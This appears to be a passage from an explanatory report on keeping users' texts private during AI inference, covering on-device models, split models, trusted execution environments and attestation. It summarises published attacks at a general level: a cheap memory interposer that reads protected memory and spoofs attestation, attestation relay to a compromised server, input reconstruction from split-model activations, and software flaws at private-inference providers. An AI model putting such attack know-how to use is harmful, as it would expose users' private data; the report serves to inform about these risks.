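The simplest way to keep a text private is to analyse it on the user's own phone or computer, so that the user doesn't have to trust a protocol or a third party. An open model doesn't need to be kept secret from the user, so the only real disadvantage is that a model must be fairly small to run on a phone.

The company would be giving away the model it wants to keep secret, but that may not be much of a loss. VirtualIdentity's nine models consist of only 768 numbers in total, and a determined user could recover close copies through queries anyway. Secrecy hardly seems worth the trouble for models this small and inaccurate.

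Osia and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the phone runs the first layers of a neural network and the company runs the rest. The phone sends the company the numbers its layers produce instead of the photo, and the user never receives the whole model. For gender estimates, they trained the network to produce nearly the same intermediate numbers for different people of the same gender, and added random noise. The company could then estimate gender but would find it hard to recognise the person.

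Splitting the model is much faster than cryptography, but it offers no comparable guarantee. The intermediate numbers still contain any information that training failed to remove, and a better attack may later recover it. Das and colleagues report that recent attacks have reconstructed users' inputs from the intermediate numbers of split models.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the server's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that the server's operating system never receives. The program can work with both the user's text and the company's model weights inside this area at nearly normal speed.

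Users also need to know which program is running, since a protected program could still save their texts. In a process called attestation, the processor signs a certificate containing a fingerprint of the program's code. If the company has published the code, outsiders can inspect it and calculate its fingerprint. The user's device sends the encrypted text only if the two fingerprints match.

The main advantage of confidential computing is speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that it reduced the amount of text a server could process by about 1% to 3% when set up well, and by 30% to 40% with some common settings. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this field and measured speed but not security. However, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found a similarly small loss of 4% to 8% on older NVIDIA chips.

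These figures are why AI companies are choosing hardware over cryptography. In November 2026 OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of customers, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (凤凰网, 2026). The service combines protected hardware with checks that customers can verify. OpenAI hadn't announced a price.

The guarantee now depends on chips and software instead of mathematics, and both have failed. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack published in September. Researchers placed a small circuit board, which costs less than $200 to build, between the processor and the memory. The board blocks some writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. On Intel's system, the researchers used this to read protected memory and to make a machine under their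 control pass as a trusted one.

The attacker needs brief physical access to the server and control of its software. That rules out most criminals, but a cloud company has both, and it is one of the parties the hardware is supposed to keep out.

Attestation shows which program is running, but not which machine the user is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can let a user check a genuine server and then redirect the connection to a compromised one. Researchers tested seven ways of linking the certificate to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include Private Processing, which Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp.

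In other cases the hardware worked but the software running inside it was flawed. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a break-in at a company that sells private access to language models. An intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source software that ran the models, and could have watched users' requests on one server on 8 November, including those sent in confidential mode. Users can confirm from a valid certificate which software is running, but not whether it has flaws.

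Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that volunteers had warned in August that some of NEAR AI's administrative controls had no password, but hadn't spotted the two other flaws the intruder needed. Miller found that professionals had audited very little of this software, so users mostly depend on such volunteers. At Venice, another company that offers private access, the key used to encrypt the model's answers travelled outside the encryption. Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could have replaced the key with their own and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed this.
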